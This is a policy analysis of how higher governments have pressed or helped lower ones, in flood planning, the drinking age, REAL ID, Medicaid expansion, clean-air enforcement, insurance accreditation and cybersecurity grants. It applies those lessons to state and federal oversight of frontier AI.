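A decade into New Zealand's Resource Management Act, according to Ericksen, research on a sample of district councils found that they had implemented too many good policies poorly, with poor outcomes. He blames this partly on how councils had reorganised themselves. Staff who wrote policies worked apart from staff who enforced them, and both worked apart from the engineers who managed floods. Engineers preferred to build defences, planners preferred to keep houses away from the water, and local politicians generally sided with the engineers to avoid a fight with property owners.

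Building flood defences can make an eventual flood more damaging. Along one stream in Palmerston North, authorities extended the channels and raised the flood banks five times in 50 years, and each improvement encouraged more development behind them. A researcher scoring the city's effort in any of those years might have rated it highly, even though the potential damage was growing.

Ericksen is less critical of the regional councils, which responded well to the Act and drew up long-term plans for areas at risk from rivers. Nobody knows how widely the local councils below them adopted the measures in those plans.

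New South Wales also had trouble with implementation. The state's manual told councils to judge each development on its merits, considering the full range of flood risks at the site, instead of applying one minimum standard everywhere. *Floodplain Development*, a paper by Molino, a consultant who had reviewed development proposals, calls this best practice in Australia but adds that councils and developers had "rarely" done it properly. In many high-risk areas, people still thought it was enough to plan for the 1% flood. One practitioner's judgement is weaker evidence than a survey, but the problem he describes is the one to expect when a government gives councils more discretion, because judging a site on its merits takes more skill than checking its height against a line on a map.

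There is little evidence on whether commitment lasts, and it doesn't clearly favour either approach. May and Burby hoped that cooperation would sustain commitment, but this found little support in New Zealand, where enthusiasm faded along with the prospect of help. In Florida, which took a firmer approach, local governments resented interference from the regional planning councils that the 1985 legislation had brought into the system, even though local officials held two-thirds of the seats. Some legislators tried to abolish the councils in 1992, and the legislature eventually redefined their role to limit interference with local planning.

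Florida later used both approaches to address sea-level rise. *Responses to Sea-Level Rise in Florida and Beyond* (2016) describes a 2011 law that gave local governments an optional planning tool for sea-level rise, and a 2015 law that required them to begin addressing flood risks, including sea-level rise, in their comprehensive plans. The sequence suggests that legislators were no longer content to rely on voluntary action, though it doesn't prove that the optional tool had failed.

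### How much the comparison proves

Florida and New South Wales differ not only in the design of their mandates but also in their hazards, political systems and property laws. Florida had also restricted public investment in hurricane-prone coastal areas, which could have influenced development regardless of local plans. With only two jurisdictions, no statistical method can fully separate the effect of the mandate from that of other factors.

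May and Burby's result is more convincing than a simple average would be because it compares reluctant and committed governments within each state. Suppose, using invented scores, that reluctant governments average 6 out of 10 for effort in Florida and 3 in New South Wales, while committed governments average 8 in both. If Florida did better only because it was richer or more worried about hurricanes, we would expect its committed governments to score higher too. They don't, so the explanation has to be something that affects reluctant governments in particular. Coercion fits, and money and technical help might too, if reluctant governments were the ones that would otherwise have spent nothing.

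Commitment causes a subtler problem, because the policy may have changed it. Two states might each start with 50 committed councils and 50 reluctant ones. The first offers help and wins over the 20 reluctant councils that are easiest to persuade, leaving the 30 most stubborn. The second relies on threats and persuades none of its 50. If a researcher compares the reluctant councils a few years later, those in the first state will probably look worse, partly because cooperation worked on the 20 that left the group.

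Threats can change commitment too. If they annoyed some of the willing councils, those councils would drop out of Florida's committed group and leave only the enthusiasts. Both effects would make coercion look more effective than it was. The three-country research ran from 1991 to 1995, several years after Florida passed its law and New South Wales changed its policy, so the commitment the researchers observed could already reflect what each state had done. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to measure commitment before a programme starts and then follow the same governments for years.

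The comparison of American states with and without mandates has a similar weakness. May (1994) found that legislatures tended to write tough statutes when state policymakers agreed that a hazard was serious. Local officials in such a state may share the concern and might have written better plans without being told to, which would make the mandate look more effective than it was.

The commitment finding is still plausible. It would be odd if threats did more for governments that were already doing the work than for those that weren't, and the American studies also found that mandates with real follow-up led to more plans. The direction of the result is more reliable than any estimate of its size. A percentage from Florida in the 1990s is a poor basis for predicting how many states will investigate AI incidents.

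### What carries over to frontier AI

The largest difference is which level of government is reluctant. In all three hazard programmes, the higher government wanted more protection than many lower governments would have chosen. On frontier AI, several states have passed laws and Congress has not. A federal ceiling would use coercion to stop committed governments from acting, which is not how coercion succeeded in Florida. May and Burby's finding about reluctant governments therefore does not support a ceiling. Their worry about putting leaders in a straitjacket is more relevant, though companies that want one national rule would reply that reducing differences between states is their aim.

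The federal government also has fewer ways to direct states than Florida had to direct its counties. A state can order its counties to write plans, but the anti-commandeering rule bars Congress from giving states such orders, so it would have to rely on conditional grants or conditional preemption. Either can put pressure on a state, but neither closely resembles a state agency sending back a county's plan and demanding a better one.

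Universal compliance, the main advantage of coercion in the hazard studies, matters less for AI safety disclosure than for hazard planning. Hazard planning depends on hundreds of local governments that each control their own land, so if one county refuses to plan, no other county can do it instead. But once a developer publishes a safety plan under one state's law, people in every other state can read it.

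Lack of capacity is likely to be a bigger obstacle for frontier AI than it was for land use. May and Deyle judged that lack of commitment usually held local governments back more than lack of capacity did, and that larger ones could generally overcome shortages of money and expertise, but they made a notable exception for enforcing building codes. Investigating a frontier developer is more like enforcing a building code than writing a land-use plan, because someone has to examine a particular technical system and decide whether it meets the rules.

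New Zealand's lessons about helping local governments probably apply to frontier AI better than its lessons about pressuring them. Its councils wrote better plans when the law was clear, central government distributed information well and the councils had capable organisations. States would need much the same from Washington. Federal testers know things about frontier models that a state could not easily find out, and a federal law that promised to share this knowledge but didn't fund the work would repeat New Zealand's mistake.

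Emergency response is the frontier AI task most like the ones in these studies. In the water-utility case, each state would have to protect its own systems, and a state that hadn't prepared would leave its own residents exposed. Reluctant states might well prepare more under pressure, as reluctant local governments did in Florida. But a state could satisfy a planning requirement by adding a paragraph on AI to its existing emergency plan. Federal officials would learn more about its readiness by watching its water engineers practise running the pumps by hand.

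## What happened when Washington used threats and deadlines?

Congress got every state to raise its drinking age to 21 within four years by threatening to withhold highway money. The federal government later threatened to stop accepting driver's licences that fell short of federal standards, but it took twenty years to carry out that threat, and then did so only in part. After the Supreme Court removed most of the threat behind the expansion of Medicaid, ten states never joined, even though the federal government offered to pay at least 90% of the cost. Congress was pressing states in all three cases, so they are a closer guide to frontier AI than cases in which a state pressed its counties.

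### The drinking age

Under the National Minimum Drinking Age Act of 1984, a state had to ban people under 21 from buying or publicly possessing alcohol, including beer and wine. That October, 27 states and the District of Columbia were out of compliance, according to *National Minimum Drinking Age* (Lipford, 1984), a briefing for Congress. Nine of those states already had a minimum age of 21 for spirits and only needed to extend it to beer and wine.

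A state that failed to comply by the end of September 1986 would lose 5% of its federal highway construction money in the next fiscal year and 10% in the year after. Texas would have lost about $100 million over the two years, and Vermont nearly $8 million. The law originally returned the money to any state that complied later, and the penalty expired in 1988, so a state might have waited for it to expire. Congress later removed that option, and *National minimum drinking age* (2024), the text now in the U.S. Code, bars states from recovering any money withheld after 30 September 1988.

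Miron and Tetelbaum's *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* lists the date each state adopted a drinking age of 21. Eleven states did so in 1985, eleven more and the District of Columbia in 1986, five in 1987 and two in 1988. Eight of the 1986 states acted in September or October, around when the penalty began.

Many states complied without agreeing. Seven arranged to repeal the new drinking age if the courts struck down the federal Act, and Texas and Kansas arranged to restore the old one once the sanctions ended. South Dakota sued and lost. Wyoming held out longest. Its lower drinking age drew young drinkers from neighbouring states and gave it a "bloody border" reputation. It complied at midnight on 30 June 1988, as Cowboy State Daily recounts in *Last Call* (2025), three months before its loss of federal money would have become permanent.

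Louisiana's change was partly nominal, because people under 21 could still buy alcohol there in practice until 1995. Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands have kept a drinking age of 18 and accept less highway money, according to the National Youth Rights Association, an advocacy group.

Raising the drinking age cost state governments very little. Legislatures had to change a number in a statute, and the police and licensing boards that enforced the old limit could enforce the new one. Bars lost some customers and 19-year-olds lost the right to drink, but neither loss had much effect on state budgets.

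The federal threat was meant to reduce road deaths among young people, and researchers disagree about how much it did. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that the drinking age of 21 had saved 21,887 lives by 2002. That estimate covers the age limit wherever it applied, so it does not show how many of those lives were saved because of the threat.

Miron and Tetelbaum compared states that raised their drinking age to 21 on their own with states that did so under federal pressure, using traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds in each state from 1976 to 2005. Across all states, a drinking age of 21 was associated with about 8% fewer deaths. Among states that changed after federal pressure began in 1984, the reduction was under 1%. The benefit came from states that had raised the age on their own, where deaths fell by about 17% in the year of the change but then mostly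 returned to trend. In a later article, *Did the Federal Drinking Age Law Save Lives?*, Miron and Tetelbaum (2009) concluded that coercive federalism had not improved public welfare in this case.

Miron and Tetelbaum suggest that the early states may have been responding to public anger about drunk driving, or enforcing the new drinking age more strictly. That would fit the hazard studies, in which committed governments did well without much pressure. But the margin of error on their estimate for the late states runs from roughly an 8% fall in deaths to a 6% rise, so the late states could have gained as much as the rest. A state-by-state comparison can also miss benefits that cross a border. They cite research finding that deaths rise where places with higher and lower drinking ages are close together. If Wyoming's change kept teenagers from Montana off the road at night, the lives saved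 could appear in Montana's figures.

Other methods give more support to the age limit itself. *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2009) compared people just under 21 with people just over it. At 21, the number of drinking days rose by 21% and the death rate rose by 9%, mainly from road accidents, alcohol-related causes and suicide. Miron and Tetelbaum object that deaths might jump at whatever age drinking becomes legal, in which case a higher limit would only postpone them.

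Evidence on adults suggests that a higher drinking age does not merely postpone fatal accidents. *Long-Term Effects of Minimum Legal Drinking Age Laws on Adult Alcohol Use* (Kaestner and Yarnoff, 2011) found 10% more fatal accidents among adult men who could always drink legally between 18 and 20 than among those who never could, but no such difference among women.

Carpenter and Dobkin later combined the birthday evidence with evidence from the changes that states made in the 1970s and 1980s. According to a summary in Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011), both kinds of evidence suggest that lowering the age to 18 would cause about eight more deaths a year for every 100,000 people in the age group. An earlier review by Wagenaar and Toomey (2002) also concluded that most of the evidence links a higher drinking age with less drinking and fewer crashes.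 A drinking age of 21 therefore probably saves lives, but the evidence that it saved as many in the states Washington had to pressure is much weaker.

### REAL ID

The REAL ID Act of 2005 required much more work from states. They had to verify the identity of everyone whose licence they reissued, and put standard security features, data and machine-readable technology on the card. The 9/11 Commission had recommended federal standards of this kind.

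If a state refused, federal agencies would stop accepting its licences at airport checkpoints, federal buildings and nuclear power plants, but the state would lose no federal money. The penalty would hurt the state's residents, most of whom had no say in how it issued licences.

States had never liked the idea of national standards for identity documents. Before the September 11 attacks, a proposal to discourage such standards had support from both parties and looked likely to pass, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The REAL ID Act of 2005*. States objected to the REAL ID Act because of its cost, its effect on privacy and its intrusion on their powers. Maine's legislature passed a resolution against it in 2007. A 2009 Minnesota law barred state officials from carrying out the Act, and a 2017 law reversed course, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *REAL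 ID Act Implementation in Minnesota*.

The Department of Homeland Security kept moving the deadlines. It postponed the first from May 2008 to May 2011 and then adopted a four-phase plan. Fox News reports that by 2016, 23 states fully complied, 27 states and territories had extensions, and six had neither complied nor received an extension. By December 2018, 38 states fully complied, and the Department eventually certified all fifty.

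Certification meant only that a state could issue a compliant card. Residents still had to get one by a separate deadline, which the Department moved from October 2020 to October 2021, then to May 2023, then to 7 May 2025. The pandemic explains some of the delay, but as Racket News points out in *Timeline*, the Act was already 15 years old when the pandemic began. The Tenth Amendment Center, which opposes REAL ID, notes that only 43% of licences complied when the Department announced the move to 2023.

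By January 2024 the share had reached 56% and was growing by about half a percentage point a month, according to the Transportation Security Administration's *Minimum Standards for Drivers Licenses and Identification Cards Acceptable by Federal Agencies* (2025). TSA, which runs airport checkpoints, believed that past extensions had led people to expect more of them and to feel no urgency. The ACLU of Maine reported before the 2025 deadline that only about 14% of Maine residents had a compliant card.

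REAL ID enforcement began in May 2025, but the rule allowed federal agencies to phase it in until May 2027. At first, TSA only gave travellers a warning and extra screening. Since February 2026, it has charged people without acceptable identification $45 for an identity check that covers ten days of travel. The fee still applied in mid-November, according to Money Talks News' *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45* (2026).

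TSA originally threatened to bar travellers without acceptable identification from flying, but it settled for a fee because there were so many of them. A TSA official told Congress in February that about 6% of travellers lacked acceptable identification, as Khaleej Times reports in *Flying without real ID?* (2026). About 2.5 million people fly each day, so TSA would have had to turn away roughly 150,000 of them.

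TSA has since said that 95% to 99% of travellers show acceptable identification, according to Biometric Update's *TSA says new ConfirmID system boosts REAL ID use at airports*. That figure includes passports, so it overstates how many people carry a compliant licence. The Act lets states issue a second, non-compliant licence, so a state can comply fully while many of its drivers carry cards that TSA rejects. Michigan Public (2025) reports that 19 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico offer licences regardless of immigration status, and that these licences no longer work at airports.

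OpenStax puts the cost of REAL ID to states at $11 billion and says the federal government was likely to reimburse only a small fraction. Divided evenly, that is about $220 million a state, more than twice what Texas stood to lose in two years for ignoring the drinking-age law. Staff time was also a constraint. In January 2026, people in New Jersey waited an average of 73 days for a REAL ID appointment. *REAL ID Wait Times in New Jersey Fall* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the wait was down to three days by November, according to the governor's office. The office credited more locations and better procedures, such as accepting digital proof of address, and said that spending had not risen.

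It is hard to tell whether any of this has made flying safer. TSA argues that better licences let its officers verify identity more accurately, which seems likely. The ACLU of Maine argues that the Act makes nobody safer and puts privacy at risk. Attacks like those of 2001 are too rare to settle the question by comparing the number of incidents before and after.

### Medicaid expansion

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid to adults with incomes up to 138% of the federal poverty level, now about $22,000 for a single person. The Supreme Court made the expansion optional in 2012 by ruling that a state that refused could lose only the expansion money, not all its Medicaid money.

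The table counts the District of Columbia as a state and uses the starting dates in *Status of State Action on the Medicaid Expansion Decision* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

| Year the expansion took effect | New states | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 27 | 27 |
| 2015 | 3 | 30 |
| 2016 | 2 | 32 |
| 2019 | 2 | 34 |
| 2020 | 3 | 37 |
| 2021 | 2 | 39 |
| 2023 | 2 | 41 |

Just over half the states took the offer at once. Nine more have joined since 2016. In seven of those, voters overruled their legislators and imposed the expansion by ballot initiative. Only Virginia and North Carolina joined without one. The later growth is therefore weak evidence that reluctant legislators eventually accept federal money.

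The ten states that have not expanded Medicaid are Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Kansas, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas, Wisconsin and Wyoming. If they did, they would pay 10% of the cost of covering the newly eligible adults. In South Dakota, which expanded Medicaid in 2023, the state's share was about $16 million in the first year and $34 million by 2026, according to Roetman in *Washington's Trigger, Not Ours*.

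That is a substantial sum for a small state, but cost alone cannot explain the refusals. Wyoming accepts a 50% federal contribution for its traditional Medicaid enrollees and turns down 90% for the adults expansion would cover. KFF's *What the Recent Elections and an Evolving Federal Policy Landscape Could Mean* points to ideological opposition in Republican-controlled legislative chambers. Party is not the whole explanation either. All ten holdouts voted for Donald Trump in 2024, but KFF's *5 Key Facts About Medicaid Expansion* (2025) shows that 21 other states that voted for him have expanded Medicaid.

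Some legislators wanted different terms. A 2024 bill to expand Medicaid failed in Mississippi because the state could not require new enrollees to work. Federal law will impose that requirement from January 2027, which could make expansion easier to pass there.

Others doubted that the federal money would last. Congress can lower the 90% share at any time, and Roetman estimates that a cut to the ordinary rate would cost South Dakota well over $100 million a year. KFF counts 13 states with "trigger" laws, under which a lower federal share would end the expansion or require the state to revisit it. Mother Jones, in *Red states are prepping more Medicaid cuts if Republicans keep Congress* (2026), counts ten states that would end it. South Dakota's voters rejected a trigger in November 2026. About 56% voted against it, according to an early count in Black Book Research's *Midterm 2026 Healthcare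 Ballot Results and Impacts Across 13 States* (2026).

The doubters had a point, since Congress did make the offer worse. Missouri, Oklahoma, South Dakota and North Carolina had received an extra five percentage points on their regular federal Medicaid matching rate for two years after expanding the program. A 2025 law ended that bonus and tightened limits on how expansion states may finance their share.

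Medicaid expansion achieved much of its aim where states adopted it. KFF's review of the research finds better access to care and less financial strain, and cites a study estimating that expansion saved 27,000 lives between 2010 and 2022. About 2.6 million uninsured adults could become eligible if the ten states that have not expanded Medicaid did so. About 1.2 million of them earn too little for subsidised private insurance and have no access to Medicaid, according to Becker's *1.2 million adults in states without expanded Medicaid fall into coverage gap*. Four of the ten states, Georgia, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin, elected Democratic governors in November who may reconsider expansion.

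### When a threat works

A state that cared only about money would compare the cost of complying with the loss it expected from refusing. If *C* is the cost, *L* the size of the sanction and *p* the chance that federal officials notice the refusal and actually impose the sanction, the state complies when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a state sees a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million. Its expected loss is $10 million, so it will refuse any demand that would cost more to meet. States also weigh political consequences, which is how Wyoming could refuse such favorable financial terms for Medicaid.

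An effective threat therefore requires a credible sanction and visible compliance, which both raise *p*, and a simple, inexpensive task, which reduces *C*.

The drinking-age law met all four. The Transportation Secretary had to withhold the money and could check compliance by reading a state's statutes. Complying took one vote and cost the state little, and a penalty of 5% or 10% was enough.

REAL ID had a far larger sanction but got much slower results. Keeping a state's residents off planes would have caused enormous disruption at airports, and the federal government would have had to answer for it, so the threat was hard to believe. Even willing states needed years to finish the slow, expensive work, so the Department could hardly refuse them more time. Each extension then rewarded the states that had waited and gave the rest less reason to hurry the next time.

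Once the threat behind the Medicaid expansion was mostly gone, willing states joined and the others could stay out with little penalty. If the original sanction had survived, most of the ten holdouts would probably have given in, because they would have been risking more than a tenth of their budgets. That is a guess, though, and a threat that large might have proved as hard to carry out as the one behind REAL ID.

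Three cases cannot prove a general rule. The drinking-age law also started with an advantage, because 23 states already complied in October 1984 and some of the others might have followed without pressure. The conditions predict only whether a state will do what Washington demands. A state can comply fully and still benefit less than a state that wanted the policy, as the dispute over road deaths shows.

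### Which frontier AI tasks fit?

Getting states to adopt a common form for AI incident reports would most resemble getting them to raise the drinking age. Suppose Congress offered each state $1 million a year for an AI incident office, on condition that it used the federal form. Switching forms might take a few weeks of staff time, so losing even a small grant would be worse than switching. A federal official could check compliance by looking at the form, and stopping the grant would not keep residents from boarding flights, as enforcing REAL ID would have.

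However, the form would have to change as models did, whereas the drinking age has stayed at 21 since 1984. Each revision would be a new demand on the states. The form would also matter only in states that collect reports, because state offices would fill it in from the reports they receive.

Sending the completed reports to Washington is just as simple, but harder to verify. If California forwarded nine reports, federal officials would not know whether the state had received nine or twelve. If developers also had to file with the federal government, officials could compare the two lists.

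Passing a standard law word for word would also meet the conditions in most states. So would refraining from passing a different one, at least in a state with no plans to regulate, because statutes are public and such a state gives up nothing by not legislating. Complying would be much harder politically for a state such as California, which already has a law that its leaders value. If Congress is ready to preempt that law, it doesn't need a threat. Threats matter when Congress has not acted, which is why the administration turned to broadband money.

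Threats and deadlines are less suited to preparing for an AI emergency, because readiness is harder to check than a written plan. A state that did badly in a joint exercise would probably need money and training, but a penalty would take money away.

Reviewing a developer's risk assessment meets almost none of the conditions under which federal threats and deadlines have worked. Suppose a company submits 200 pages arguing that its new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. A competent review would require biologists, people who can test the model, and access to the company's own results, and few states could assemble all of these by a deadline. Washington might hesitate to impose a sanction strong enough to justify the expense, such as keeping the model out of any state that had not reviewed it.

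A state under threat could have one employee read the summary and sign a certificate the same afternoon. A federal official could confirm that the certificate arrived on time. To find out whether the review was any good, she would need experts to repeat it, so the federal government would end up doing the work itself.

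## What have shared enforcement, grants and model laws achieved?

States have readily joined cooperative programmes but have carried them out less well. Most states enforce the Clean Air Act themselves and every state has an accredited insurance regulator, yet federal auditors have found weaknesses in both systems. States and cities liked a third programme, which paid them to improve their cybersecurity, but it had trouble keeping its funding.

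The three approaches depend on state consent to different degrees. A state that neglects its clean-air plan faces federal penalties. States designed the insurance scheme themselves, though Congress was considering taking the work away from them. The cybersecurity grants were offers that states could decline.

### Clean-air plans

McCarthy (1997), in *Highway Fund Sanctions for Clean Air Act Violations*, and EPA's *Status of Active Sanctions Clocks under the Clean Air Act* describe a cycle with these steps:

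1. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six pollutants in outdoor air, including ozone and lead.
2. States monitor their air and send EPA the data, which show where pollution exceeds a limit.
3. A state with such an area writes an implementation plan. It may choose which industries or activities to restrict, as long as EPA-approved models show that the cuts will be large enough.
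4. EPA approves the plan or rejects it. A rejection starts a clock, as does a state's failure to submit a plan or carry one out.
5. If the state has not fixed the problem after 18 months, companies opening or expanding large plants in the area must offset each ton of new emissions with at least two tons of cuts there.
6. After 24 months, the federal government may also block many highway projects and grants.
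7. EPA must write its own plan for the area within two years of rejecting the state's plan or finding that the state never submitted one.

A state avoids sanctions if it has an acceptable plan and carries out the measures in it, even if its air pollution stays above the limit.

The threat of sanctions usually seemed enough. Between 1990 and October 1997, EPA gave states formal notice 855 times and imposed sanctions in only 14 cases, according to McCarthy. Six of the 14 took effect while a government shutdown had closed EPA, and ended when it reopened. EPA withheld highway money only twice, from small areas of Montana and Missouri. Some of the other notices may have concerned late paperwork, so counting all of them as successes for coercion would be wrong.

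McCarthy also points out that state officials may use the threat themselves, since it gives people in the state who already want cleaner air a better argument. A governor's air quality staff, for example, can tell reluctant legislators that the state will lose highway money if they don't pass the necessary laws.

A federal plan is a less convincing threat, because it is hard for EPA to write and unpopular in the state. EPA prepared one for six California counties in 1994 only because a federal court ordered it to. The plan took effect on 14 February 1995, and Congress cancelled it eight weeks later.

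A later federal plan also suffered a setback. The Clean Air Act's "Good Neighbor" provision requires a state to keep its emissions from interfering with air quality in downwind states (Congressional Research Service, 2025). EPA rejected a number of states' ozone plans under this provision and imposed its own, but the Supreme Court suspended the federal plan in June 2024. In January 2026, EPA proposed approving state plans it had earlier rejected.

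EPA also has trouble meeting its own deadlines. In EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Takes Action to Prioritize Cooperative Federalism, Improve Air Quality Faster*, the Trump administration counted 685 state plans that its predecessor had left unresolved, 322 of them overdue. A state that submits a plan on time may therefore wait years to learn whether EPA will approve it.

### Uneven enforcement

States employ most of the inspectors needed to enforce an approved plan. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Must Improve Oversight of State Enforcement* (2011) compared their work with national goals. States had inspected an average of 89% of major air polluters within two years, and only eight states met the goal of 100%. States entered 35% of high-priority air violations into federal databases within the required 60 days, and only two states met that goal in full.

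The auditors also combined three measures of enforcement: how many facilities a state inspected, how often inspectors found serious violations, and how often final actions included a penalty. For air enforcement, the highest and lowest state scores were almost 50 percentage points apart. The auditors warned against using the score to judge any one state. Alabama ranked first for air but missed two national goals.

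EPA was partly to blame. Its internal list of the most significant guidance on air enforcement had nine documents, but a public website listed more than 200. One state official complained of policy "overload". EPA's ten regional offices also interpreted the guidance differently, so what counted as good enforcement depended partly on which office supervised the state.

EPA can revoke a state's authority to enforce the law, but it would then have to do the state's work. Smaller interventions succeeded more often. The auditors' examples come from water pollution, where states enforce federal law under a similar arrangement. In 2004, EPA took over more than 20 permits in South Carolina after the state's legislature passed a law that conflicted with federal rules. The legislature then changed the law. In 2006, EPA took over stormwater inspections in Colorado, and the state later increased its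 own enforcement. These interventions were credible because EPA had enough staff to carry them out.

Later audits suggest that uneven enforcement persisted. The national total of air compliance checks fell only slightly in fiscal year 2020, the first year of the pandemic. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly* (2021) found that the change in checks at high-emitting plants ranged from an 88% fall in one state or territory to a 234% rise in another.

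An air agency's size alone does not guarantee good enforcement. EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight* (2024) examined plants that avoid stricter rules because their permits cap their emissions. A plant that exceeds its cap may pollute as much as a major source. Since at least 2006, EPA had not made sure that two of the country's largest air agencies, in Texas and California's South Coast district, identified an important group of these plants, partly because EPA had relied on guidance it couldn't enforce.

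It's hard to say how much state plans have cleaned the air, because the Clean Air Act also sets federal limits on cars and power plants, which would have cut pollution whatever the states did.

### California's waiver

The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. California, which had standards before the federal government did, may set stricter ones with a waiver from EPA, which EPA must grant except in limited circumstances. EPA has granted more than 75 waivers under presidents of both parties, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026).

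Other states may copy California's vehicle emission standards but not write their own. Under the U.S. Code's *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*, the copied standards must be identical to California's, and both California and the other state must adopt them at least two years before the model year. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia have adopted California's rules, according to Grist's *Under Trump, California's clean car rules are essential — and vulnerable*. The states using California's current standards accounted for 40% of new-car sales in 2022, and many carmakers have built all their vehicles to those standards.

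The statute still lets California seek waivers and other states copy its standards, but the federal government is trying to limit the use of both powers. In 2025, Congress cancelled three waivers, including the one for California's phase-out of new gasoline-powered cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber repeal federal rules. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* records that California and ten other states sued, arguing that a waiver is a decision on one state's request and not a rule. The courts had not decided this by November 2026.

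EPA tried to open four more waivers to repeal in June 2026. Federal judge Beryl Howell blocked the attempt on 2 September, and the Senate effectively ran out of time to vote. In November, senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to reverse Howell's ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). California's earlier car standards remain in force.

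States that copy California also depend on the waiver, because they may copy only standards for which California has one. If Congress let one state set stricter frontier AI rules and others copy them, developers would face at most two sets of rules. But a single federal decision could end the stricter rules in every state that had chosen them, so Congress would need to specify who could withdraw the permission and on what grounds.

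### Accrediting insurance regulators

States do most insurance regulation in the United States. An insurer usually sells in many states, so a regulator in Ohio needs to know whether a company based in Tennessee can pay its claims. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, writes model laws for this purpose.

NAIC gives states an incentive to pass these laws by accrediting their insurance departments. To qualify, a department must have the necessary laws, enough resources to carry them out, and sound procedures for examining insurers' finances. According to NAIC's *Accreditation* (2023), an independent team reviews each department at least once every five years, with smaller checks every year. A committee of regulators from around the country then votes in private on whether to accredit the department.

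Accreditation lets other states rely on the home state's examination of an insurer. For example, a Tennessee insurer that sells in 30 states can go through one financial examination if those states trust Tennessee's regulator, but may face several if they don't. Tennessee's insurers therefore have a reason to want their state accredited, and they can press its legislature to pass the required laws.

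The scheme began after several large insurers failed in the 1980s. A House investigation led by John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, began in May 1988 and blamed poor management, fraud and ineffective state regulation. NAIC began discussing accreditation that September, adopted its standards in June 1989 and began certifying departments in June 1990. NAIC was trying to head off federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pressure Mounts to Curb Insurance Industry Guard*.

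The model laws spread quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Regulation Is About to Get Tougher* reported that by 1993 nearly every state had passed some of them, including states that had not yet asked for accreditation. By 2001, NAIC had accredited 47 states and the District of Columbia. In 2023, it counted all 50 states, the District and the U.S. Virgin Islands as accredited.

It is less clear whether NAIC's accreditation scheme improved regulation. In its 1992 testimony *Insurance Regulation*, GAO, Congress's auditor, credited the scheme with spreading the standards. But it found the standards weak and the review teams inconsistent, and saw no proof that accredited departments could regulate insurers effectively. In 1991, GAO had told Congress that NAIC had no authority to make states adopt or enforce its standards.

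Some of these weaknesses later became clear when several insurers failed after a fraud that prosecutors attributed to the financier Martin Frankel. GAO's *NAIC Accreditation Program* found gaps in the accreditation reviews of Tennessee and Mississippi, the main regulators of several of those insurers. NAIC had improved the program by then, adding model laws and training reviewers better, but accreditation still did not guarantee that a regulator would notice a fraud.

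The number of insurance failures is also weak evidence that accreditation worked. Failures peaked at 40 companies in 1991, and there had been seven in 1993 when the Los Angeles Times counted them. Accreditation was too new to deserve much credit for the drop. Some companies, such as Executive Life, had invested heavily in risky bonds that lost much of their value in 1989, and the weakest may already have failed by 1993.

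### Grants for cybersecurity

Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program in the 2021 infrastructure law, with $1 billion over four years. States could decline the grant without losing other money. To take part, they had to set up a planning committee and write a cybersecurity plan for federal approval. The law required them to pass at least 80% of the money to local governments, including 25% for rural areas.

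States and localities also had to pay part of the cost. The federal share was generally 90% in the first year and fell to 60% in the fourth. For a project costing $1 million a year, they would have paid $100,000 in the first year and $400,000 in the fourth. A falling federal share encourages governments to join early and take over the costs gradually, but a poor county may have to drop a project when it can no longer pay its part.

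The programme was very popular with state and local governments, according to Route Fifty's *Government funding deal reups cyber grant program* (2025). In *Reauthorize State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program*, the National Association of Counties credits it with raising minimum standards of readiness and helping states improve their plans. The association represents governments that received the money, so it is not a neutral judge. Readiness is worth measuring, but a comparison of how often attackers got into similar cities with and without the grants, and how quickly those cities recovered, would be better evidence.

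The programme's main weakness was unreliable support from Congress. Its legal authority expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it in November as part of a deal to end a government shutdown. Neither that deal nor a longer extension that the House passed the same month provided new money, according to StateTech's *Congress revives state and local cyber grants* (2025). The House bill would also let governments use the grants to protect systems that use AI.

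The authority lapsed again in another shutdown in early 2026. MeriTalk reported that a federal law giving companies and governments a legal framework for sharing information about cyber threats lapsed with it. The lapses removed the legal basis for funding cooperation on cybersecurity and for some of the information sharing, even though no state had refused to cooperate.

In May, officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee asked Congress to renew the grants. They said cyberattacks, including some that used AI, were overwhelming many states' resources, according to White's *US states urge Congress to renew cybersecurity grants*. In June, Washington State took applications for what its technology agency, WaTech (2026), called the last round of funding. The state had about $5.4 million to award and received more than 200 applications. An equal split would give each applicant less than $27,000,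 which is too little to pay a security specialist for long.

A state can hire staff with a federal grant, but it may hesitate if it expects the money to stop after two years. New Zealand's councils had a similar problem with planning help that never arrived.

### Does cooperation need a threat behind it?

Some political scientists think voluntary cooperation works best in the "shadow of hierarchy", when people expect the government to impose something worse if a voluntary scheme fails and so are more likely to make it work. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) draws on the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf and uses "hierarchy" to mean decisions by legislatures and executives. It introduces a set of studies of how far European industries and regulators needed such a threat.

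Of the three American programmes, accreditation supports this idea most strongly. Rough Notes' *NAIC Analysis and Opinion*, a commentary in an insurance trade magazine, contrasts the responses to two insurer failures. After Baldwin-United collapsed in the 1980s, Congress put no pressure on the states, and NAIC published a pamphlet on the company but left its own system for spotting weak insurers unchanged. After Executive Life failed, Congress pressed the states hard and they acted.

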